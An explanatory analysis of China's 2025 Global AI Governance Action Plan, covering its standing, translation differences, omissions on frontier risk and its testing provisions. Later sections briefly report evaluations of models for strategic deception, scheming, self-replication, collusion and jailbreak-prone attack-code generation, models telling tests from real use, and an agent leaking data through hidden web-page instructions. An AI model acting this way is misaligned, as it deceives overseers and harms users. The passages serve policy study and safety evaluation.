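# Risk, safety and restraint provisions in China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan

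## What is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, and what force does it have?

The Global AI Governance Action Plan is a short policy text on how governments, companies and international bodies should develop and oversee artificial intelligence (AI). It came out in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the opening day of the World AI Conference (WAIC). According to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), by the US standards body ANSI, the plan builds on the Global AI Governance Initiative that President Xi Jinping proposed in October 2023, and it came out a few days after the White House's AI action plan.

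WAIC is an annual event in Shanghai that combines a trade fair, a scientific meeting and diplomacy. The 2025 edition ran from 26 to 28 July and had more than 100 side forums, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a recap by Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China and hosted one of the forums. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, opened the conference for the second year running; nobody of that rank had attended before 2024. He proposed there an international body for AI cooperation, which China founded with other states a year later as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The event's full title includes a "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance", and China hosted a ministerial session there with over 30 other countries and international organisations.

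### What the text contains

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English version, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). It opens with a preamble on the opportunities and risks of AI, lists six principles in a single sentence, and sets out 13 numbered points. The principles are AI for good and in the service of humanity, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. The table lists the subject of each point and, for the seven that bear on safety, the safety element.

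| Point | Subject | Safety element |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opportunities of AI | – |
| 2 | Innovation | – |
| 3 | AI across industries | – |
| 4 | Digital infrastructure | – |
| 5 | Open ecosystem | Technical safety guidelines for open-source communities |
| 6 | High-quality data | – |
| 7 | Energy and environment | – |
| 8 | Standards and norms | International technical standards on security |
| 9 | Use by the public sector | Regular safety assessment of AI in public services |
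| 10 | AI safety governance | Risk assessment, testing, emergency response, traceability |
| 11 | Global Digital Compact | UN scientific panel and UN dialogue on AI |
| 12 | Capacity building | Platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments |
| 13 | Multi-stakeholder governance | Safety cooperation between companies |

Point 6 also mentions data security, but this means protecting people's data rather than making AI systems safe. Safety is a minor part of most of the marked points. Point 12, for example, is about helping developing countries build up their own AI. Mutual recognition (one country accepting safety test results from another) is one of the six items it lists, alongside joint laboratories and training programmes.

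Only point 10 is entirely about safety. It has 163 of the roughly 1,590 words in the English text, or about a tenth of the plan. It is the longest point, followed by point 5 at about 145 words. I doubt that a word count can settle whether a tenth is a little or a lot for a plan that has "governance" in its title but whose first four points are all about growth.

The wording is a better guide to the plan's force. All six sentences of point 10 begin with "We need to", a phrase that occurs 26 times in the plan. The plan never uses "must" or "shall", the usual words for an obligation in English legal drafting, and it uses "should" only in point 9, on what public bodies ought to do. Point 10 uses the verb "explore" for two of its more demanding ideas. One is tiered management, which means sorting AI systems by type and risk and applying stricter rules to the higher levels, and the other is a system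 for tracing AI services to prevent misuse. It uses the firmer verb "build" for the testing and evaluation system. Point 13 contains nothing stronger than "support" and "encourage".

The plan also names no country, not even China, and addresses its call to "all parties". It sets no deadline or budget and makes nobody responsible for carrying it out. It presents the organisations it mentions, such as the International Telecommunication Union and the two UN mechanisms in point 11, as forums that deserve support.

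### What standing it has

The plan is neither a treaty nor a Chinese law. It bears no signatures, and no legislature or ministry issued it as a binding rule. Its authorship is also unclear. According to the foreign ministry's page, the conference published it, while ANSI wrote that China announced it through Premier Li. In the text, an unidentified "we" "hereby put forward" the plan.

In its recap, Concordia AI credited the plan with strong support for international safety measures but called its practical impact uncertain, because the plan was released under the WAIC banner and not directly by the central government. It added that nobody had publicly identified government bodies to implement the plan, or a clear mechanism for doing so.

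Four days after the release, however, the Chinese state submitted the plan to the United Nations in its own name. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, sent it to the Secretary-General with a letter dated 30 July, titled *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* in the UN's Spanish edition. Fu (2025) presented the plan as further follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, the UN's agreement on digital cooperation. He asked only that the UN circulate the letter and the plan as a General Assembly document under agenda item 13, which covers follow-up to UN conferences in the economic and social fields. The UN circulated them as document A/79/980. Circulation puts a text on record as a member state's submission and does not involve a debate or a vote.

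The letter resolves part of Concordia AI's doubt. After 30 July 2025 it is difficult to treat the plan as just a conference handout, because an ambassador acting for his government had offered it to every UN member as a basis for action. The rest of the doubt remains, because a letter to the Secretary-General assigns no tasks to any Chinese ministry or company. The plan is therefore best read as a diplomatic position that other governments can quote back to China but no one can enforce.

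Some of the plan's vocabulary also points to the central leadership. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, the Chinese government first wrote of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI, and first called AI a "global public good", in an official readout from spring 2025. The plan's preamble repeats the first phrase and closely paraphrases the second, so its drafters were working from language the leadership had already approved.

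A year on, the signs of the plan's standing were mixed. Xi himself opened WAIC in July 2026, and Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, listed what China had contributed to AI governance since his 2023 Initiative:

- a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building
- an action plan on capacity building "for Good and for All"
- an initiative on international cooperation in applying AI across the economy ("AI Plus")
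- the proposal to found WAICO

Neither the Chinese nor the English text of the speech mentions the Global AI Governance Action Plan, in the list or elsewhere. The omission could be innocent, since the list leans towards help for developing countries and the plan formally belongs to the conference. But the list does include the WAICO proposal, which Li had announced at the same conference in 2025. The closing document of the 2026 conference, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), doesn't mention the plan either, although it repeats several of the plan's themes, including tiered management and support for the two UN mechanisms.

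Chinese scholars have given the plan a much larger role. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao et al. (2026) wrote that a new stage of global AI governance began with the plan's release, as the focus moved from statements of principle to mechanisms, capacity building and projects. They also placed the plan at the centre of China's international work on AI. They prepared the report for a forum at WAIC 2026, a setting that favours a generous view of what WAIC 2025 produced. Much of the progress they described, such as the General Assembly's creation of a scientific panel on AI, took place in institutions with their own mandates and may not have resulted from the plan.

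In *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for the state news agency Xinhua, Liang (2025) went further and wrote that the plan reflected "broad international consensus". Little evidence supports this, since the text lists no endorsing states and Concordia AI reported that the ministerial session at the conference produced no immediate outputs.

### The Chinese and English versions

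The UN document marks both the Chinese and English versions of the plan as original, so neither is officially a translation of the other. Where they differ, a reader cannot simply disregard one.

The English and Chinese texts differ in the first sentences of the preamble. In English, AI *is* "an international public good that benefits humanity". The Chinese text, as Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025) printed it from Xinhua, uses 也可以是, "can also be". The English therefore presents as fact what the Chinese presents as a possibility, which depends on how countries develop and share the technology. According to Concordia AI's summary, Li said at the conference that AI *should* be an international public good. A government arguing against technology barriers has a stronger case with "is" than with "can be". The Chinese wording should be treated with some caution, because Digital Watch's *China’s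 Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a separate English version that gives Xinhua as its source, has no "can be" either. The UN's Spanish edition follows the English.

The Chinese text also lacks the English version's 26 instances of "We need to". Most of its sentences have no subject and begin with a bare verb, as in "explore tiered management" or "establish a testing system". The preamble introduces all of them with 呼吁, "call on", so the Chinese is no more binding than the English, even though the bare verbs can look like commands. The only place it uses a word for "should" (应) is again point 9.

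The plan's safety content is hard to interpret because the word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (freedom from accidental harm) and security (protection against threats). Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explained that this blurs debate about Chinese policy, since the same word can refer to the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests in international discussion, to the cybersecurity of a model, or to control over politically sensitive content. When China's leaders spoke for years of keeping AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable, Sheehan judged from the context that they had national security and sovereign control in mind more than the technical safety of the systems.

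English versions have to choose each time, and they do not always choose alike. *Anquan* occurs seven times in point 10 of the Chinese text; the official English has "safety" for four of these, "security" for two and "secure" for one. In point 8 the official English has technical standards on "security", where Concordia AI's summary of the same passage has "safety". The principle 安全可控 is "safety and controllability" in the plan, while the English of Xi's 2026 speech renders the same four characters as "secure and controllable". (Spanish has the same difficulty as Chinese, since *seguridad* covers both meanings.)

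Chinese standards for generative AI use the word in its political sense. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a critique from the week of the plan's release, described a set of these standards due to take effect that November. They list 31 main "safety and security" risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. Alex Colville, who wrote the critique, also asked three Chinese chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two replied with statements about the government's care for ethnic cultures and named no programmes.

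This is good evidence of what *anquan* covers in Chinese domestic regulation, but weaker evidence of what it covers in the plan, which does not mention political content. Sheehan took an ambiguous 2024 Communist Party call for AI *anquan* oversight to concern large-scale public hazards, because it appeared near food, drug and biological safety in the document. Read the same way, point 10 looks mostly technical, because the term appears alongside data protection, interpretability (the ability to see why a model gives the output it does) and the prevention of misuse. Still, the plan never defines the word, and its principle of respect for national sovereignty gives each government room to apply its own definition. That matters most for the mutual recognition of test results in point 12, because a Chinese certificate of *anquan* could attest that a model will not help to build a weapon, or that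 it gives approved answers about Taiwan, or both.

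## Does the plan address the risks of the most advanced AI?

The plan addresses the risks of the most advanced AI only by implication. It does not mention that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, might help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, or that people might lose control of it. Point 10 calls for assessing and testing AI risks, but a government could include or leave out the most severe ones without departing from the text.

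### Which risks appear in the text

The word "risk" occurs five times in the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (once in the preamble, once in point 8 and three times in point 10), and never with an example. The plan does name particular harms, but mostly in other points and in passing:

- bias and discrimination (points 6 and 8)
- threats to privacy, personal information and data security (points 6, 9 and 10)
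- misuse and abuse of AI technologies (point 10)
- heavy use of energy and water (point 7)
- unequal access to AI, above all for developing countries (points 4, 11 and 12)

It also touches on patents and software copyright, cultural diversity, duplicate investment, and the rights of women and children.

The plan contains nothing on the harms at the centre of the international debate on frontier AI: biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that use AI, models that deceive people, loss of human control, and military use. It also omits some harms that much weaker systems can cause, such as disinformation and job losses.

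The nearest thing to a catch-all is the sentence in point 10 on tracing AI services "to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI technologies". Using a chatbot to plan a chemical attack would certainly count as abuse. But the Chinese text, as Huanqiu printed it, has only 误用、滥用, roughly "mistaken use and abuse". This is milder than the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, which WAIC issued in July 2024 and which follows the same two words with 恶用, "malicious use". The 2023 Initiative also includes 恶用, and the English text of Xi's 2026 speech includes "malicious use".

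The plan's short diplomatic format did not prevent it from going into detail on some subjects. It calls for water efficiency standards, recommends low-power chips and mentions the documentation of programming interfaces. These details weaken the defence that the plan is silent on the dangers of the most advanced AI because such a text has to stay general and a list of dangers would soon be out of date.

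They also had warnings, several of which Concordia AI recorded at the same conference. Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank that evaluates AI systems and helps set standards, told a plenary session that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zheng Nanning, an academician who had briefed the party's Politburo on AI three months earlier, said that once AI ran its own training, it could develop beyond human prediction and control. On the sidelines, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a statement about future systems that may deceive people and escape their control. Shanghai AI Lab also published a framework for managing severe risks, including cyberattacks.

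The China AI Safety and Development Association, a government-backed network of leading institutions, had gone further than the plan. It started work in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the association proposed in its founding document early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The article also concluded that frontier safety comes second to development and growth in China's governance of AI, at home and abroad. The inventory above fits that judgement, but a low priority for frontier safety cannot fully explain what the plan leaves out, because it also omits disinformation and terrorism, which have long concerned the Chinese government.

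### Where "frontier" occurs

"Frontier" occurs once in the plan's English text, in the first sentence, which describes AI as "a new frontier in human development". The word translates 新领域, "new field", and does not refer to frontier models. The description was already a stock phrase. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opened with almost the same words, and the English text of the 2023 Initiative translates the same Chinese as "a new area of human development".

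The Chinese word for the "frontier" in "frontier AI" is 前沿. It also occurs once, in point 1, where the plan encourages all parties to explore 技术前沿创新 together, which the official English version renders as "cutting-edge innovations in AI technology". Both "frontier" and 前沿 therefore appear in passages about opportunity, and neither is used to translate the other.

The plan thus has no term for the models that would pose most of the severe risks. Point 10 proposes exploring tiered management, which might eventually single out these models, but the plan gives no criterion for the tiers. Beijing was already familiar with the concept of frontier AI. As Sheehan recounted, China joined the United States, the European Union and others in November 2023 in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which focused on risks from frontier AI. The closing statement of WAIC 2026, which Jiemian published, does describe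 "frontier AI technologies" as a danger, with potential threats to infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport.

### What "safety and controllability" can carry

The plan comes closest to addressing loss of control in one of its six principles, "ensuring safety and controllability" (安全可控). "Controllability" appears once more, also in the preamble, in a list with safety, reliability and fairness. It does not appear in any of the 13 points, so no proposed action is tied to it.

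"Controllable" could well describe a system that its operators can correct or switch off, which would support reading the plan as covering loss of control. But the term does not specify who controls what. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments on the 2026 event, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A country that trained its models on domestically made chips could call its AI controllable in that last sense even if nobody could predict what the models would do.

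The Chinese preamble is even looser. The English version says AI itself must be controllable, while the Chinese applies the word to AI's *development* (其发展的), which could simply mean that the state can steer the industry. The Chinese wording could also be read as more demanding, since a government that controls development can slow it down, but one noun is weak evidence for that reading in a plan whose fourth point is headed "Accelerating digital infrastructure construction".

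Sheehan cited a 2024 article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, that used the same phrase more specifically. It called for advanced technology for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models" and for research into "frontier safety technology". The plan does not specify which systems it means.

Chinese officials have also used plainer wording. In September 2021, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and the 2023 Initiative used nearly the same words. This wording specifies who is in control, of what, and for how long. The Initiative also uses "controllable" in a separate passage, so its drafters apparently didn't think that word made the clause on human control unnecessary. This is weak evidence, however, because official texts often repeat themselves.

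Li Qiang used a version of the formula in his opening speech on the day the plan came out, saying that however technology changes, it must remain a tool for humans to harness and control, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025). Concordia AI, whose staff attended the ceremony, summarised the official account as saying that humanity should always control AI. The remark makes it difficult to see the plan's omission as a change of policy. But it does not make up for the omission, because the authorities never published Li's full speech, whereas China sent the plan to every UN member four days later.

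### What the plan kept and dropped from earlier texts

*Contribution by China* (UNCTAD, 2025), China's submission to a UN commission on science and technology, reproduces the 2023 Initiative, the 2024 Shanghai Declaration and the plan in full, each in Chinese and English. The table compares the three documents on the subjects most relevant to this section.

| Subject | 2023 Initiative | 2024 Shanghai Declaration | 2025 plan |
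|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Human decision-making and supervision" when using AI against AI risks | Absent |
| Testing | By risk level | By risk level | Of risk, with no mention of levels |
| Tiered management | "Carry out" | Absent | "Explore" |
| Military AI | "Prudent and responsible attitude" | Absent | Absent |
| Terrorists and organised crime | Present | Present | Absent |
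| Disinformation | Present | Present | Absent |
| Hacking and malware | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Effects on jobs | Absent | Present | Absent |
| AI's own energy and water use | Absent | Absent | Present |

The Initiative applies human control to AI in general. The Declaration narrows this, requiring human decision-making and supervision only when AI technologies are used to prevent AI risks. The plan contains neither provision. It also makes a smaller change in the same direction. The Initiative calls on developers to improve the explainability and predictability of AI, while the corresponding sentence in the plan lists interpretability, transparency and safety, omitting predictability, which of these qualities is the most closely related to keeping a system under control.

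The record on testing is more mixed. Both earlier texts have a testing and assessment system based on "risk levels" (风险等级), under which the most dangerous systems would presumably face the most demanding tests. The plan drops "levels" (等级) but keeps the rest of the phrase, so the idea of grading appears only in the separate and more tentative phrase on tiered management. But the plan uses a firmer verb, "build", where the Initiative would "promote the establishment" of the system and the Declaration would encourage countries to establish one.

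China dropped its language on military AI earlier than its language on human control. The Initiative called on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in developing and using AI for military purposes. The call was already weak, since it ruled out no weapons or uses. Neither of the WAIC documents has an equivalent, so readers have to look outside the plan for China's position on military AI. The setting may explain the omission, because WAIC is largely a civilian trade and science event, and China submitted the plan to the UN under an economic and social agenda item.

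The plan avoids confrontation, which helps to explain its remaining gaps. The verb "oppose" occurs four times in the English text of the Initiative, once in the Declaration and not at all in the plan. The Initiative opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion and interfere in other countries' affairs, as well as "unilateral coercive measures" that cut countries off from AI supplies. The plan has only a mild call to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Disinformation, terrorism and military AI all involve an adversary, so including them could have made wide agreement harder to win. This explains less about loss of control, which need not involve a hostile party.

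The other feature is that large parts of points 3, 4, 6 and 12 follow, sometimes phrase for phrase, the capacity-building plan that China issued in September 2024 to help developing countries benefit from AI. In both texts, for instance, China promises to help the Global South "truly access" AI and singles out the digital rights of women and children. The capacity-building plan has a short section on making AI safe, reliable and controllable, but nothing on human control, weapons or military use. Drafters who worked from it would have found little about severe risks to include in the new plan.

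In his WAIC speech of July 2026, Xi used language that the plan lacks. He said that AI must always be under human control and called for measures to "forestall loss of control", but he did not mention military AI. The Jiemian text of the conference's closing statement also contains the wording on human control. Arcesati described the speech's passage on loss of control as Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, but doubted whether it showed concern about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In the same DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggested a reason for the new emphasis, which came a year after the plan. While Chinese models lagged behind, she wrote, decision makers saw the safety of foundation models (the large models on which many applications run) as a distant problem, and they talk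 about it more now that those models are approaching the frontier.

### Two readings of *anquan*, tested on point 10

Even if the plan names no severe risks, they might still be covered by *anquan*, the word it uses for both safety and security, though this is disputed.

In *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), an interview with Alex Colville of the China Media Project, Sheehan said that official use of "AI *anquan*" (人工智能安全) had moved over the previous year away from political and content control and closer to the Western sense, which includes potential catastrophes. His main evidence was the 2024 party decision on AI oversight. He added in his own article that the decision deals with AI-generated content in a separate section, so the *anquan* clause must be about something else. He also reported on an official explainer of the decision that fits his view less well, because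 it mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations but no risks specific to frontier AI.

Less than a year later, Colville argued the opposite in his critique for the China Media Project. He named Sheehan among those who see Chinese and Western views converging, and wrote that the two differ in fundamental ways. Part of his case concerns a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer, Sheehan's colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, had taken the pledge as a sign of surprising agreement between Chinese and foreign developers. Colville observed that ten of the 17 had also contributed to China's domestic standards for generative AI, which put political risks first. He inferred that the signatories probably understood "safety" in the same way as those standards. He added that no company can legally launch a model in China without first filing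 it with the internet regulator and meeting the regulator's standards.

The two positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Colville granted that some risks in the standards match international ones, and he approved of dialogue on catastrophic risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025) discussed the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding Chinese document of September 2025 that does name weapons misuse and loss of control, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They wrote that political content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and that this was unlikely to change. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to read an undefined *anquan* as senior party documents use the word or as the regulator's standards do.

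Point 10 uses *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", seven times. Four of these uses have a fairly clear technical sense. Two are in "data security", one describes secure development standards, and one appears beside interpretability and transparency as a quality of AI systems. The other three are in the phrase "safety governance", which could cover almost anything. That phrase appears in the heading, in "safety governance framework" and in the closing call for international cooperation.

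The surrounding text gives some support to Sheehan's reading. Emergency response suits accidents and attacks better than banned opinions, and the official English version refers to "AI safety risks and threats" in the same sentence. But the Chinese version says only 威胁信息共享, "sharing of threat information", a phrase more typical of cybersecurity. It would fit a cyberattack on an AI company at least as well as a model that escaped human control.

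Parts of the same paragraph could support Colville's reading. Point 10 asks for stricter management of data security in the collection of training data and in model generation, and the domestic standards, as he described them, require developers to filter training data to control what a model says. Point 10 also proposes tracing AI services to prevent abuse. A regulator could use such a system to find someone who made a toxin with a chatbot's help, or someone who made a satirical video. But the paragraph does not mention content, values, public opinion or social order. The 2023 Initiative mentions public opinion and social order in its passage on disinformation, and the plan dropped both, along with human control.

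The revisions removed both the language that would have supported Colville's reading and the language that would have supported Sheehan's. The remaining wording slightly favors Sheehan's because it is mostly technical, though it concerns data protection and software security more than catastrophe. Practice favors Colville's, because a Chinese ministry building the testing system in point 10 would find a mandatory set of tests already in place for generative AI, with political content at the top.

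## What does the plan ask for in safety testing and emergency response?

The plan asks governments and companies to assess the risks of AI, test AI systems, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. Most of these requests are in point 10, with smaller ones in points 9 and 12. The plan does not specify what the tests should look for, who should run them or what should happen to a system that fails. Several Chinese institutions were already working on the first two questions when the plan came out, and have since published a good deal of testing.

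### The measures in points 9 and 10

The table lists the measures in point 10, with the verbs used in the official English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and in the Chinese text that Huanqiu printed. The plan doesn't say who should carry out each measure, so the last column is an inference based on who has the power or knowledge to act.

| Measure | English verb | Chinese verb | Who would have to act |
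|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | conduct | 开展 (carry out) | Governments and their scientific advisers |
| Tiered management | explore | 探索 (explore) | Regulators and standards bodies |
| Testing and evaluation system | build | 建立 (establish) | Regulators and test laboratories |
| Threat information and emergency response | promote | 推进 (advance) | Cybersecurity agencies and companies |
| Data protection standards | improve | 完善 (improve) | Regulators |
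| Secure development standards | implement | 实施 (implement) | Developers |
| Interpretability, transparency and safety | enhance | 提高 (raise) | Research funders and developers |
| Traceability of AI services | explore | 探索 (explore) | Service providers and regulators |
| Open platforms for best practices | advocate | 提倡 (advocate) | Anyone |

This point of the plan first asks for risk assessment. The Chinese term, 研判, means studying a situation and forming a judgement, which a committee of experts could do without testing any models. In the English version, the purpose of the assessment is "to establish a widely recognized safety governance framework", while the Chinese version lists the framework as a separate task. The point's only reference to timing is the word "timely".

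The plan does not define tiered management, but Chinese standard-setters have since taken it up. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, China's main standards body for AI safety, TC260, included the "classification and grading" of AI applications in the 2026 priorities it published in April. The word "applications" suggests that TC260 will sort systems by use. A powerful unreleased model might then fall outside every tier.

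The testing clause is firmer because it calls for a 体系 (system), meaning a whole apparatus of standards, laboratories and procedures, which a few one-off tests would not satisfy. Two months after the plan, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 similarly recommended that China establish "an AI safety assessment system". Carnegie Endowment (2025) singled out that recommendation but cautioned that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature, in China and everywhere else. A government could therefore set up laboratories before their tests can produce meaningful results.

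The English and Chinese versions differ on emergency response. The English asks parties to promote "the sharing of information as well as the development of emergency response", while the Chinese asks them to advance the building of *mechanisms* (机制) for both. A mechanism is a standing arrangement, with named contacts, an agreed definition of a reportable incident and rules on how quickly to report one. Two governments that occasionally emailed each other about a faulty model would satisfy the English wording but hardly the Chinese. However, "advance" does not commit anyone to completing the mechanisms. Neither version specifies whether they should be national or international, so Concordia AI's description of the provision as a "global framework" for sharing threat information goes beyond the text.

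China's handling of OpenClaw in early 2026 gives an idea of how such a mechanism works at home. OpenClaw is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and it spread through China very quickly. Concordia AI traced the official response:

- On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of security risks in some versions.
- In mid-March CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data.
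- A week later the Ministry of State Security published its own safety manual.
- CNCERT then issued separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers.

Chinese agencies can evidently circulate a warning about AI within weeks. In the OpenClaw case, they used existing cybersecurity channels and warned mostly about familiar problems such as malicious plug-ins and leaked data. The case did not test whether they would pass a warning to a foreign government or notice early signs that people were losing control of a model.

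Other countries are not obviously better prepared. For the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), Chinese and foreign experts assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. They found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They counted emergency response and the cross-border exchange of risk information among the clearest gaps. A report from the same conference a year earlier was more specific than Point 10. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it proposed emergency protocols under which countries would suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of models.

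The clause on secure development standards targets companies. These standards typically cover who may change training code, how a developer checks outside components, and which reviews a model must pass before release. The word "implement" implies the standards already exist, but the plan doesn't name any.

The same sentence calls for more investment in "technological research and development" and for better interpretability, transparency and safety. It sets no amount or share, and as worded, the investment is for technology in general. Interpretability still matters for testing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) noted in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. If researchers could see why a model behaved well, they could better judge whether it would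 go on doing so.

Traceability means being able to find out later which service produced an output and perhaps who asked for it. A company that runs its own chatbot can do this with logs, identity checks and hidden marks in the text or images. The Chinese word 制度 suggests a set of rules more than a piece of software. These rules would have little effect on models that people download and run themselves because, as Tse and colleagues explained, users can leave out the marks or strip them from the model.

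Point 9 contains the plan's only recurring task: public bodies should "regularly" assess the safety of the AI they use in services such as healthcare, education and transport. This is one of the more practical requests in the plan, since a hospital or transport authority can write test results into its purchasing contracts. But the point sets no interval, and it would allow the office that bought a system to assess it. It also applies only to systems already in public service, so it would not cover a new model still in a company's laboratory. The Chinese is slightly weaker here too. Its "should" (应) is in the sentence about public bodies leading the way in using AI, and the sentence on assessment has a verb with no "should".

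### Who tests AI in China

The China AI Safety and Development Association would be the obvious candidate to run a national testing system. But shortly before the plan came out, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that, unlike the British and American AI safety institutes, the association does not test models itself. The paper concluded that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions and that its structure spared the government from choosing among rival institutions.

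The association's members include Tsinghua University and three organizations that evaluate models: CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The association uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Singer and his co-authors added that the quality of the members' evaluations is sometimes unclear.

The association has standing but few resources. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. At WAIC 2025 it organised the conference's first main session on safety, where an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, publicly confirmed that the government supported the association. But in autumn 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers. It could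 not have carried out the testing in point 10 with the resources it had then.

CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, has done more of the practical work. It runs the voluntary safety commitments that 17 companies signed in December 2024. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models, and advance frontier safety research.

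In July 2025, the association released a revised version at its WAIC session. Concordia AI reported that the revision broadened the sixth commitment to cover "preventing safety and security risks in frontier fields" and the abuse of AI in high-risk scenarios. The revision did not define those risks, and it dropped the earlier references to agents and robots. It also added a seventh commitment on international dialogue. Five more companies had signed by then (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE), bringing the total to 22.

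The total of 22 may overstate how many companies signed the revised version. AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek, one of the original 17, was conspicuously absent from the second round, while Concordia AI described the five newcomers as joining the original group. Both could be right if the total includes companies that signed only the 2024 text.

A larger weakness is that outsiders cannot check the promises. CAICT's website summarises 43 practices that companies use to meet the commitments, but Concordia AI found the summaries generic and uninformative about individual companies. Some Chinese companies had also signed the international safety commitments that developers made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, but AI Frontiers reported that none of them had fulfilled those. Chinese rules already require some testing of generative AI, so the voluntary commitments matter most for the risks that those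 rules leave out, but their wording is vaguest on these risks.

CAICT's own tests are more informative. In November 2025 it published results, summarised by Concordia AI, for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". When people without expertise asked the models for attack code, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more sophisticated attempts to bypass their safeguards.

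In a report released at the same time, CAICT rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority, reasoning that it would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. But in February 2026 it added "frontier safety" to its benchmark, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and the first published results concerned agents running on users' devices. Concordia AI said it was unclear when CAICT would test for the full range and publish the results.

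### Red lines and early warnings at Shanghai AI Lab

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, has come closest to the testing that point 10 would need for the most advanced models. It wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI and released it at the same conference as the plan. The framework defines red lines, which are intolerable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning of them.

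Assessors place a model in one of three zones by considering together where people use it, who or what could cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. Developers may release a green-zone model as usual and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For a red-zone model, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control. Unlike the plan, the framework specifies what should happen after a bad result, but Shanghai AI Lab has no power to make other developers follow the framework.

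Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) then applied the method to 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, all from Alibaba or DeepSeek, and ten were foreign, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Thirteen of the 18 were open models that anyone could download. The tests included hacking exercises in which a model had to break into a server and find a hidden string of text, questions about mistakes in biological laboratory procedures, and conversations designed to change someone's opinion. In another test, an agent had to copy itself onto other machines without human supervision.

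The table gives the results and shows which areas the laboratory updated in its next edition, version 1.5 of February 2026.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Updated in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most models possibly in the yellow zone | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Yes |
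| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned | No |

No model crossed a red line, but this offers limited reassurance because the laboratory called its boundaries preliminary and both set them and graded the models. It said it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks without more detailed work. It also found that newer models were gradually scoring worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

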